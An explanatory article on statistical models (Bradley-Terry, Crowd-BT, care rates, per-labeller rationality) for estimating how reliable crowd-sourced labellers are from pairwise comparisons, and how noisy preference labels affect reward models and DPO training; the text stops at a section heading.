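# Estimating how reliable crowd-sourced labellers are from their pairwise comparisons

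## Why it matters who made each comparison

Companies that build chatbots pay people to compare answers. A person is typically shown a question with two possible answers and picks the better one, and the company then trains its system to produce more answers like the ones people picked. Each such choice is a pairwise comparison, and the person who makes it is a labeller. Statisticians were using pairwise comparisons to rank sports teams long before chatbots existed, and the method suits anything that people find easier to compare than to measure, such as the difficulty of a text. Some labellers read both items carefully, but others guess or have misunderstood the task. Estimating a labeller's reliability means working out, mainly from the comparisons themselves, how far to trust that person's choices.

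### Where the comparisons come from

A crowd-sourcing platform, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, is an online marketplace that divides a large job into small tasks and offers them to many people for pay. Other firms, such as Scale AI, recruit labellers and sell the labels.

How closely organisers watch their labellers varies widely. For an early language model that summarised Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, hired people through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling firms. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. Anthropic checked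 its labellers less. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), some 20 people supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers banned a few labellers for very poor work but did not filter the rest by any direct measure of quality, and later found that labellers agreed with them only about 63% of the time. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes their hope that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would serve as well as a smaller set with more checking. The crowd was small, however, with each of the 20 main labellers supplying about 4% of the data on average.

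A severe labeller and a lenient one may give the same answer different marks out of ten, but they can still agree about which of two answers is better. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) also cites controlled experiments in which comparing put a lighter mental load on people than giving absolute ratings did. Some organisers collect comparisons faster by asking for rankings. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so a labeller who is briefly distracted can spoil all 36.

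### The Bradley-Terry model and the missing labeller

To turn choices into scores, most organisers use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item an unobserved score, its utility, and makes the chance of preferring one item to another depend only on the gap between their utilities:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

This is the logistic function. When two items have equal utility, the chance of choosing either one is 50%. A utility gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing the better item, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten to every utility doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps. Fitting the model means searching for the utilities that make the labellers' choices most probable.

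In a league table of chatbots, the items are the chatbots, and there is plenty of data on each. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes one with 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons. When the aim is to train a chatbot, the items are single answers, and a typical answer appears in only one comparison, which is far too little to estimate its utility. Organisers therefore train a neural network, the reward model, which takes in a question and an answer and outputs a number that stands in for the utility. For each comparison, the training imposes a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability that the formula gives to the labeller's actual choice. The finished network can score answers that nobody has compared. But if a labeller misjudged an answer, there is usually no other judgement of that answer to check against.

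A bad comparison can affect the finished chatbot whether it is trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimisation (DPO). In RLHF, the language model writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores each one, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. DPO skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly, so that the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, but replaces utility with the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training, multiplied by a constant.

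This procedure ignores who made each comparison. The usual fit pools all comparisons, which assumes that all labellers share one preference mechanism, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Sun and colleagues trace the assumption to a particular term in their derivation, where each labeller perceives an answer's utility plus a private bias. The formula follows if the difference between the biases for the two answers has a standard logistic distribution. That distribution has a fixed spread, so the fit treats an expert and an inattentive labeller as equally noisy. Other models give each labeller a separate accuracy or rationality (a number that multiplies the utility gap). But almost all deployed systems assume a single typical labeller, according to Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*.

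Suppose half of a crowd follows the formula and the other half flips coins. On a pair with a true gap of 1, the crowd picks the better item about 62% of the time, halfway between 73% and 50%, so the pooled fit estimates the gap as 0.47. It estimates a true gap of 3 as 0.98. Large gaps shrink by a larger proportion than small ones, so multiplying every estimate by the same constant can't correct them. The items stay in the right order if the same mixture of people judges every pair, but may not otherwise. For example, say one answer is 3 better than a rival and another is only 1 better. If only coin-flippers judge the first answer and careful labellers judge the second, the first will look no better than the rival and the second will rank above it.

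### Four reasons to disagree

Freedman and colleagues report that labellers and researchers disagreed on 23% to 37% of comparisons in early RLHF projects. The low figure comes from a summarising project by Stiennon and colleagues, in which labellers matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, and the high figure comes from Anthropic. InstructGPT's rate of 72.6% agreement falls in between, but it measures agreement among labellers. These figures, which date from 2020 to 2022, are weak evidence of bad work, because the researchers on the summarising project agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

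One cause of disagreement is guessing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, expect guessing wherever nobody monitors the work, because tired people save effort. They model it as a coin flip that ignores both answers, so a guesser is as likely to mislabel an easy pair as a hard one. Labellers with limited skill, by contrast, make mistakes mainly when the two answers are close in quality. Someone who cannot program, for example, may still notice that one piece of code is plainly unfinished.

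A labeller who misreads the task makes consistent errors, so collecting more labels from that person only adds more of the same errors. In the extreme case, the labeller has the question backwards and picks the worse item every time. A milder case occurred in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). According to Stiennon and colleagues, the labellers were judging a different kind of quality from the one the researchers had in mind, and the trained model wrote summaries that the labellers rated highly and the researchers did not. The question itself may be at fault. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), labellers agreed with each other 62% of the time when they gave one overall verdict, but 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety when asked about each separately.

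Labellers can also disagree because their tastes differ, in which case nobody is wrong. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two collections in which several people had judged each pair. They found clear disagreement on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other, and read samples of these to look for the causes. Length came up most often, in 38% and 44% of the sampled cases. For instance, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one chatbot wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. Mistakes in the answers came up in only 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects personal preferences and not labellers' errors. That may well be true, but their method would have had trouble detecting labellers' errors. They looked for causes in the answers, and two answers nearly always differ in length or layout, so a disagreement caused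 by a labeller choosing at random would look much the same as one caused by a preference for short answers.

Distinguishing error from genuine disagreement matters because the remedies differ. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves the word "noise" for disagreement that comes from inattention, error or unclear instructions, and treats disagreement rooted in beliefs and experience as signal worth keeping. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates random variation from systematic variation, whose structure a model can learn. Labellers will not always fit into one category, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that some have no settled preference to report.

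The obvious check on a labeller, counting how often they side with the majority, doesn't distinguish between the four causes. A labeller who guesses, one who lacks skill, and one who likes short answers in a crowd that likes long ones can all agree with the majority 70% of the time. If most of the crowd has misread the task, the person who understood it gets the lowest score.

The count also depends on which pairs a labeller gets. If the crowd is so large that its majority always favours the better item, a careful labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry formula sides with that majority 73% of the time when every pair has a gap of 1, and 95% when every pair has a gap of 3. A labeller who flips a coin on half of the pairs but gets only pairs with a gap of 3 also scores 73%.

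Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest. The researchers' agreement with each other ranged from about 65% to about 80%, depending only on the difficulty of the pair. When they left out the labellers with poor agreement rates, the reward model did not improve.

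### What wrong comparisons do to a model

In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured how noise in comparisons affects training. A large reward model compared pairs of answers written by a smaller language model, and the researchers treated its choices as correct. They then corrupted a set share of these choices, trained the language model on them with DPO, and counted how often the reward model scored the language model's new answers above its old ones. Below 30% noise, ten more points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, ten more points lowered it by 20 to 30. Arithmetic probably explains part of the difference. In a hundred comparisons, right choices outnumber wrong ones by 80 at 10% noise, by 20 at 40%, and by none at 50%. Training still helped a little at 45% noise, but it did harm when the choices were random.

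Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, using newer models and real collections of comparisons. They flipped 20% or 40% of the labels, trained two small language models, and used GPT-5 to compare the models' answers with the ones they gave before any preference training. They tested a reward model by having it pick the best of 20 answers. The table gives the win rates for ordinary training, where 50% means no gain.

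| Method | Language model | Data | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Llama-3.2-3B | Dialogue | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| DPO | Llama-3.2-3B | Summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| DPO | Qwen-3-1.7B | Dialogue | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| DPO | Qwen-3-1.7B | Summaries | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |
| Reward model | Llama-3.2-3B | Dialogue | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
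| Reward model | Llama-3.2-3B | Summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Reward model | Qwen-3-1.7B | Dialogue | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Reward model | Qwen-3-1.7B | Summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |

Scores fall in every row, and in one row the reward model chooses worse answers than the language model gives by default. The labels are noisier than the column headings show, because the collections already contained wrong labels before anyone flipped more. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong, flipping 40% at random would bring the total to 45%, which is well inside the range where losses were steep in the earlier experiment.

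Ordinary quality checks can miss the damage from wrong labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons with a growing share of the labels reversed. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved at 16% reversed labels in a small network and at 33% in a larger one. The usual measure of a reward model, the share of pairs it orders correctly, had dropped by less than one percentage point at 10% reversed labels.

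It is less clear whether it matters which pairs are mislabelled. Wu found that reversing the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left most of it intact. Gao and colleagues had also tested concentrating errors on close pairs, and found no significant difference from spreading them evenly. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Wu reversed all of the closest pairs, whereas a labeller of limited skill would get at least half of them right on average.

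*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a milder effect. With 25% random labels, a reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test, fell only from 0.843 to 0.804. But a random label is right half the time, so only about one label in eight was reversed. RewardBench also measures only whether the model ranks responses in the correct order, which barely changed in Wu's experiment either.

Nobody knows what share of the labels in the real collections is wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates it at 1.4% in one public collection, 39% in Anthropic's and 48% in another. If 48% of the labels were wrong, they would be nearly useless for training, so the higher estimates probably count many genuine differences in taste as errors.

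Some of the damage can be undone. Wang and colleagues changed the DPO formula to allow for an assumed share of wrong labels. With 40% of the dialogue labels flipped, the Llama model's win rate was 85.6% with their version, compared with 69.8% for ordinary DPO. Their correction uses one error rate for the whole collection, which suits an experiment that flips labels at random, but real errors come from particular people. If four labellers in ten choose at random and the other six never err, 20% of the crowd's comparisons will be wrong. An organiser who could identify those four could drop their work and have no errors left.

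## Ranking texts by reading difficulty, where the right order is known

Graded school texts have a known order of difficulty, so researchers can use them to test whether a statistical model can distinguish good labellers from bad ones. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, asked people which of two texts was harder to read, ranked the texts from the answers, and compared the ranking with the official grades. Their model, Crowd-BT, extends the Bradley-Terry model of pairwise comparisons to estimate the texts' difficulty and the labellers' reliability together. Dawid and Skene had done something similar in 1979 for sorting items into categories.

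### One extra number per labeller

Crowd-BT gives each labeller an accuracy, a, which is the chance that the labeller follows the true order of a pair. Let p be the Bradley-Terry probability that item A ranks above item B. A labeller can end up choosing A in two ways. Either A ranks higher and the labeller follows the order, which has probability a·p, or B ranks higher and the labeller reverses the order, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − p). Adding the two gives the whole model:

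P(labeller chooses A) = a·p + (1 − a)(1 − p)

When a is 1, the right-hand side reduces to p, and the labeller's votes count as they do in the plain model. When a is 0.5, it equals 0.5 for every pair, whatever the utilities are, so the labeller's votes have no effect on the ranking. When a is 0, it equals 1 − p, the chance that a perfect labeller would choose B. Every vote for A then counts as a perfect labeller's vote for B, so someone who has the question backwards is as useful as someone who has it right.

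Most labellers fall in between. If two items start with equal utilities, a vote pushes the gap between them in proportion to 2a − 1, where a is the labeller's accuracy. A labeller with an accuracy of 0.75 pushes half as hard as a perfect one, and a labeller with an accuracy of 0.2 pushes 60% as hard in the opposite direction.

Unlike a simple count of agreements with the majority, the formula also accounts for how hard each pair is to order, so it doesn't penalise labellers who happen to get close pairs. The model treats the order of two close items as uncertain. A labeller with an accuracy of 0.8 picks the item with the higher utility 64% of the time when the utilities differ by 1 and 77% when they differ by 3, compared with 73% and 95% for a perfect labeller.

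The formula is less convincing for very easy pairs. Under it, a labeller with an accuracy of 0.8 still gets one pair in five wrong when the gap is as wide as that between a nursery rhyme and a legal contract. This reasonably describes a labeller who sometimes guesses or misreads the question, but not one with limited skill. Other models instead multiply the utility gap by a number for each labeller.

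### How the fit works

The fitting procedure searches for the utilities and accuracies that together make the labellers' choices most probable. The computer adjusts the utilities while holding the accuracies fixed, then adjusts each accuracy while holding the utilities fixed, and repeats both steps until the values barely change.

Suppose a labeller judges ten pairs, each with a gap of 3, and picks the item with the higher utility in nine of them. A perfect labeller would average 9.5, so the estimated accuracy is 0.94. If the gaps were only 1, a perfect labeller would average 7.3. Nine is above that average, so the estimate would be 1, its maximum.

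Chen and colleagues normally start the alternation with every labeller's accuracy at 1, so that the first ranking is the plain Bradley-Terry one. The starting values matter because reversing the sign of all the utilities and replacing each accuracy a with 1 − a gives exactly the same probabilities. Every solution therefore has a counterpart with the reverse ranking that fits the comparisons equally well, and the starting values decide which of the two the fit reaches. Starting at 1 amounts to assuming that most of the crowd is better than chance.

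If that assumption is doubtful, Chen and colleagues recommend using questions whose right answers the organiser already knows. Each labeller's initial reliability estimate is then the share of these questions they got right. They suggest that an organiser without such questions could make some from pairs on which more than ten labellers voted and at least 90% agreed. This would not help if the crowd had misread the task, because the answers it agreed on would be wrong.

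If a text wins all its comparisons, raising its utility always makes those wins a little more probable, so the best-fitting utility is infinite. The same thing happens if one group of texts never loses to the rest. Crowd-BT prevents this by adding a virtual item with a fixed utility. For each real item, the fit includes one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against the virtual item, both judged by a perfect labeller. Raising a text's utility makes its imaginary loss less probable, and eventually this outweighs the gain from making its wins more probable. The setting λ controls how much weight the imaginary results get.

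### Simulated labellers

Chen and colleagues first tested the model on simulated data, where they knew every labeller's true accuracy. They created 100 items with true scores between 1 and 100 and picked 400 pairs at random. Ten of 100 simulated labellers judged each pair, for a total of 4,000 judgements, or about 40 per labeller. The table shows ranking accuracy, the share of all item pairs that the fitted utilities put in the right order.

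| Average labeller accuracy | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, everyone starts at 1 | Crowd-BT, starting from five known-answer pairs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 | 0.882 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.918 | 0.917 |
| 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 0.500 | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| 0.333 | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |
| 0.166 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.878 |

Crowd-BT gains less than two points with a good crowd and seven with a crowd whose average accuracy is 0.667. When most labellers are wrong, the usual starting values produce a largely reversed ranking with an accuracy of 0.109. Reversing that ranking would give 0.891. Testing each labeller on five pairs with known answers raises the accuracy to 0.897. Five answers are a very rough test of any one person, but the 500 answers from the whole crowd leave no doubt about the ranking's correct direction. The result at an average accuracy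 of 0.5 probably involved some luck, because such a crowd barely favours either direction.

Another simulation, with an average accuracy of 0.667, divided 4,000 judgements in different ways. Collecting one judgement on each of 4,000 pairs gave a ranking accuracy of up to 0.955, compared with at most 0.810 for 20 judgements on each of 200 pairs. Labellers therefore don't need to judge the same pairs for the fit to compare them, as long as they judge the same items. Each item here appeared in 80 comparisons. In most chatbot training, an answer appears in just one, so the fit would have no way to connect its labeller with any other.

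The correlation between estimated and true accuracy ranged from 0.945 to 0.972. This is about as high as it could be with only 40 judgements per labeller, since marking those judgements against the true order would have given a correlation of about 0.96. But the simulated accuracies were spread from 0 to 1, which makes labellers easy to tell apart. If accuracies varied by about ten points around 0.8, even marking against the true order would give a correlation of only about 0.85. The simulated labellers were also as likely to misjudge an easy pair as a close one, and real people probably aren't.

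*Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2018) reports individual scores for six simulated labellers, who compared wines by quality and reversed the true answer at rates of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. A related model, which also used measurements of each wine, estimated the rates at 3.2%, 8.6%, 17.6%, 19.6%, 24.6% and 27.3%. Every estimate was within three percentage points of the true rate, and the six were in the right order. However, each labeller judged every pair in the collection, which is far more work than anyone does on a crowd-sourcing platform.

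### 624 people and 491 texts

For the test with people, Chen and colleagues used 491 documents, each with an official reading level from 1 to 12, matching American school grades. On the platform CrowdFlower, 624 labellers in the United States and Canada saw passages from random pairs of documents and chose the one that was harder to read and understand. Each labeller could judge at most 40 pairs, so that a few busy people wouldn't dominate. The labellers made 12,728 comparisons in total, about 20 per labeller and 52 per document.

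Crowd-BT put 69.8% of the document pairs in the right order at its best setting of λ, compared with 68.2% for plain Bradley-Terry at its best. Crowd-BT did better than plain Bradley-Terry at all five settings tested. A model that gives each labeller a different amount of noise reached 68.6%. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting did worst, at 67.0%, perhaps because it treats a vote of three to two the same as a vote of five to nil.

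The 1.6-point lead is small, and Chen and colleagues gave no margin of error for it. Other researchers have since got similar results from slightly different versions of the data. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, ran eight methods on 472 of the texts, and Crowd-BT came first with 70.0%, against 68.0% for the plain model. The lead is therefore unlikely to have come from a quirk in one program, but these results aren't independent confirmation because the judgements came from the same people.

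The gain is about as large as the simulations would predict for a good crowd, which is how Chen and colleagues describe this one. The overall score is much lower than in the simulations, where a good crowd produced rankings that were about 90% right. With some 52 judgements per document, random mistakes should largely cancel out, so much of the remaining error is probably common to most of the labellers. Weighting the labellers differently cannot remove errors that nearly all of them make. Such errors could arise because the labellers saw passages rather than whole documents, because neighbouring grades are hard to tell apart, and because what adults find hard to read may differ from what the grades measure.

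### What the exercise says about one labeller

The reading exercise tests the ranking directly but the labellers' scores only indirectly. Weighting votes by estimated accuracy improved the ranking, so the scores must have contained some information about the crowd as a whole. That improvement doesn't show whether a particular person's score was right, and Chen and colleagues didn't report how the scores compared with the share of each person's judgements that matched the grades.

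They did publish the spread of the scores, and about half of the labellers came out as perfect. This is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because an estimate reaches the maximum of 1 whenever a labeller does at least as well as a perfect labeller (one with a true accuracy of 1) would on average. A perfect labeller does that about half of the time, and many weaker labellers also reach the maximum. On 20 pairs with a gap of 1, roughly one in five people with a true accuracy of 0.8 would get a score of 1.

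Even with an answer key, a few judgements can't give a precise estimate of a labeller's accuracy. If a labeller with accuracy a answers n questions, the standard error of their score is √(a(1 − a)/n). For an accuracy of 0.8 and 20 questions, that is 9 percentage points, so the score could easily be anywhere from 62% to 98%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

Suppose an organiser gives 20 such questions to 624 people, of whom 31 are guessing and the rest have an accuracy of 0.8. The organiser dismisses everyone with fewer than 14 right answers. This catches about 29 of the guessers, but it also dismisses about 51 of the others.

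Crowd-BT has less information than such a test provides, because many ordinary pairs are close and the right answers are unknown. Even if the fitted utilities were exactly right, 20 judgements on pairs whose utilities differ by 3 would leave a standard error of about 10 points for the same labeller. On pairs that differ by 1, the standard error would be about 23 points, making the labeller hard to distinguish from someone guessing.

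Known-answer questions cost money, since a labeller answering one isn't producing a new label. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler studied this trade-off in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, for estimates of quantities such as prices. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites their rule of thumb that organisers who judge people on these questions alone should use as many as the square root of the number of labels each person provides. For 20 labels that means four or five questions, which estimate a person's accuracy with a standard error of nearly 20 percentage points. This may be good enough for weighting votes, where the errors partly cancel across a crowd, but it is a poor basis for dismissing someone. In a simulation with 31 labellers, *Cheaper and Better* (2015) found that more known-answer questions led to better choices of whom to employ. If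 organisers reuse a small set, labellers learn to recognise the questions and warn each other.

Pavlichenko and Ustalov (2021), in *IMDB-WIKI-SbS*, used more test questions when they asked people which of two faces looked older. Every page had three ordinary pairs and one known-answer pair, and the average labeller did about 20 pages. The researchers blocked labellers who failed. The two people in a known-answer pair were always more than 20 years apart, so the test would catch someone who was guessing or had the question backwards, but not someone who was merely bad at judging ages.

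### Treating errors as guesses

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, describe a labeller in a different way. With probability h, the care rate, the labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model, and otherwise flips a coin:

P(labeller chooses A) = h·p + (1 − h)/2

For labellers who do at least as well as chance, this model is equivalent to Crowd-BT. Multiplying out the Crowd-BT formula gives (2a − 1)·p + (1 − a), which is identical to this model's formula when h = 2a − 1. A labeller who reverses 20% of answers and one who guesses on 40% produce the same pattern of choices, so no amount of data could show which description is true.

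The formulas stop matching when a is below 0.5, because h would have to be negative. The lowest care rate is 0, so the fit treats a labeller who has the question backwards as a guesser and ignores their votes, whereas Crowd-BT would reverse them. This wastes some information but greatly reduces the risk of an upside-down solution.

The new fitting method calculates, for each comparison, the chance that the labeller was being careful. If a labeller with a care rate of 0.6 chooses an item that had a 95% chance of winning, the chance that they were careful is 0.57/(0.57 + 0.20), or 74%. If they choose the item with the 5% chance, it is 13%. The method sets the labeller's new care rate to roughly the average of these chances over all their comparisons, and uses the same chances to weight their votes when it updates the utilities. Repeating the two steps never makes the fit worse, but it may settle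 on a solution that isn't the best one.

The method is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior assumption about labellers and updates it with the data. In the main experiments, the prior counted as ten extra comparisons per labeller, nine careful and one guessed. A labeller who has judged only 20 pairs therefore can't get a care rate above 0.97, which prevents the falsely perfect estimates seen in the reading exercise. However, a third of that labeller's estimate comes from the prior.

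Aczel and colleagues tested the method on collections of judgements about chatbots and compressed images. Their most informative data came from 112 people who compared the output of 28 image-compression programs and chose the image closer to the original. Fifty of them had passed a screening for colour vision and sensitivity to faint shapes. To check how stable the results were, the researchers repeatedly resampled the labellers with replacement and refitted each model. The table shows how often each model ranked first the same program that topped a public competition's leaderboard.

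| Labellers | Bayesian Bradley-Terry without labeller scores | Google's version of Crowd-BT | Bayesian model with care rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 screened | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| 62 others | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| All 112 | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

Care rates seem to make a large difference when some labellers are poor. However, Google's program is a simplified version of Crowd-BT, so the table doesn't compare the new method with the one Chen and colleagues used. The advantage is also confined to first place. With all the labellers, all three models scored 0.921 on Kendall's tau, which is the number of item pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of all pairs.

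The result for first place also depends heavily on the settings. When Aczel and colleagues gave the model without labeller scores a much stronger prior on the utilities, it ranked the right text first 99.5% of the time, up from 77%, but its Kendall's tau fell from 0.924 to 0.904. An organiser who only needed the winner could have got nearly all of the improvement without estimating anything about the labellers.

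The answer keys are also weaker than school grades. For the image programs and the larger chatbot collection, Aczel and colleagues used public leaderboards. For the other four collections, they used the ranking from the full data. Comparing against that ranking tests whether a model gives consistent answers, not whether they are right. Two of the three researchers worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of labeller evaluation and paid for the image study.

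They also checked the care rates against how often each labeller agreed with the final ranking. The correlation was 0.55 among the screened labellers and 0.72 among the others. Some correlation was almost inevitable, because the ranking came from the same judgements and agreeing with it raises a labeller's care rate. The correlation was probably lower among the screened labellers because they were so similar to each other. Some of the others agreed with the final ranking less than half the time.

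### Countries, digits and faces

Country populations are a better reference for checking rankings than a leaderboard is. In *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019) asked 199 people on Mechanical Turk which of two countries had more inhabitants. Each person judged 16 of the 105 possible pairs of 15 countries. With each model at its best setting, the plain Bradley-Terry model ordered 92 pairs correctly, Crowd-BT 93, and a model of their own 94. With a heavily weighted virtual item, all three ordered 92 correctly.

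A difference of one or two pairs is far too small to choose a model by. The exercise does show that labeller scores can't correct every error. Each pair had about 30 judgements, so random errors had little influence, yet at least 11 pairs stayed wrong under every model. Several of the countries have nearly equal populations, and most people may share the same wrong idea about others.

A single number may also not be enough to describe a labeller's reliability. Gupta and Narayanan had five simple computer programs pick the higher digit in about 370,000 pairs of images of handwritten digits. The programs were right between 60% and 72% of the time. A majority vote was right on 78.0% of pairs, and a model with one error rate per program was right on 78.1%. Letting each program's error rate vary with the kind of pair raised this to 79.7%.

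The face comparisons are the largest of these datasets with human labellers, covering 9,150 photographs of people of known age and 250,249 pairs. Shejole and colleagues found that scoring the labellers barely improved accuracy. Plain Bradley-Terry ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly, Crowd-BT 79.2%, and the best of eight methods also 79.2%. Pavlichenko and Ustalov had admitted only the top half of the platform's labellers and blocked those who failed the tests, so few unreliable labellers remained.

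Shejole and colleagues then added artificial labellers who chose at random, always picked the same side, or reversed the right answer, until these made up 44% of the crowd. The plain model's ranking got much worse, while the rankings from models with labeller scores remained good. If the organiser shuffles the sides, Crowd-BT treats someone who always picks the left-hand item as a guesser and ignores their votes, without having to model the habit itself. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.pairwise.noisy_bt.NoisyBradleyTerry* (2023), a free program, estimates this habit separately and reports it alongside each labeller's skill.

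Labeller scores can also make a ranking worse. Shejole and colleagues simulated 500 labellers, none of whom reversed their answers, and found that the plain model ranked items better than Crowd-BT when judgements were scarce. The smallest simulation had 2,000 judgements, or four per labeller. A score based on four judgements mostly reflects chance, so weighting votes by it adds more noise than it removes.

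## Estimating how finely each labeller discriminates

Crowd-BT doesn't suit careful labellers of limited skill, whose mistakes fall mainly on close pairs. The Boltzmann-rational model does, by giving each labeller a rationality, β, which multiplies the utility gap:

P(labeller k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β_k(u_i − u_j)))

When β is 1, this is the plain Bradley-Terry formula, and a gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing the better item. For the same gap, the chance is 88% when β is 2 and 62% when β is 0.5. A labeller with a β of 0 chooses at random on every pair. A labeller with a negative β tends to choose the worse item, and does so more often as the gap widens.

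β also has a meaning in terms of noise. Suppose a labeller perceives each item's utility with some random error and picks whichever item seems better. Nordio, Tarable and Leonardi (2023), in *Ranking a Set of Objects using Heterogeneous Workers*, set β to the inverse of the typical size of these errors, so doubling β halves the errors. The word "rationality" is therefore a little misleading. A low β may come from poor eyesight or an unfamiliar subject, and neither is irrational.

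### Why choices reveal only ratios

The log-odds of a choice are the logarithm of the chance of picking the better item divided by the chance of picking the worse one. Under this model, they equal β times the utility gap. A labeller who picks the better item 88% of the time has log-odds of about 2, which fits a β of 2 and a gap of 1, a β of 1 and a gap of 2, or a β of 0.5 and a gap of 4 equally well. More answers from the same person would let us estimate the product more precisely but would still leave both factors unknown. Shejole and colleagues note that the same is true of a whole crowd. Multiplying every β by ten and dividing every utility by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

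*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that nobody can identify β without a set of known utilities. In *Relatively Rational*, Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024) estimate ratios of rationality from choices alone. The two claims are compatible. One labeller's choices determine only the product of β and the utility gap between the two items. Two labellers who judge the same pair face the same gap, so dividing one's log-odds by the other's cancels the gap and leaves the ratio of their βs. If labeller A picks the better item 88% of the time and labeller B picks it 73% of the time, their log-odds are about 2 and 1, so A's β is about twice B's, whatever the gap is.

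A and B don't need to judge the same pair, because utility gaps add up. Suppose A picks text 1 over text 2 in 73% of cases and text 2 over text 3 in 73%, while B picks text 1 over text 3 in 73%. A's log-odds for text 1 over text 3 would then be 1 + 1 = 2 and B's would be 1, so A's β is again twice B's. But the comparisons have to form a loop, as they do here between texts 1, 2 and 3. If A had judged only texts 1 and 2, and B only texts 2 and 3, any ratio of their βs would fit the data.

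The ratios between labellers' β values are enough to decide whose votes should count for more, but they can't show how reliable the crowd is as a whole, because doubling every β has exactly the same effect on the choices as doubling the distances between items. A labeller who guesses at random can still be identified without fixing the scale, since a β of 0 stays 0 on any scale.

A program still has to report its results in some unit. Shejole and colleagues shift the utilities to average 0, rescale them to have a root-mean-square of 1, and adjust every β to match. The shift loses no information, because comparisons carry none about the items' average utility, as Goldberger and Rudi (2026) note in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*. The rescaling, however, makes β depend on the items. Someone judging texts from all twelve school grades will get a higher β than the same person judging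 only texts from grades five and six, because the unit of utility is larger when the texts are more varied. An organiser therefore can't compare β values from different projects unless the projects share some items.

An absolute scale needs information from outside the comparisons. According to the survey, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues obtained it in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* by asking people for feedback on a task with known utilities, which isn't feasible for most tasks. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses money, in a setting where people choose between allocations with different payments. If raising a payment by one unit raises the log-odds of choosing that allocation by 0.5, the person's β is 0.5 per unit of money. This works because the people choosing also receive the payment. A labeller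 comparing texts has no such stake in the choice, and paying them more for choosing one of the answers would bias their judgement.

The direction of the ranking must also be fixed because, as with Crowd-BT, reversing the sign of every β and every utility gives a solution that fits equally well. Shejole and colleagues start every labeller at a β of 0.8. When they tried other starting values on the face comparisons, each value performed the same as its negative. Since one of the two rankings is the reverse of the other, their accuracies can match only if the reversed ranking is flipped before scoring.

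### Limited skill or lapses of attention

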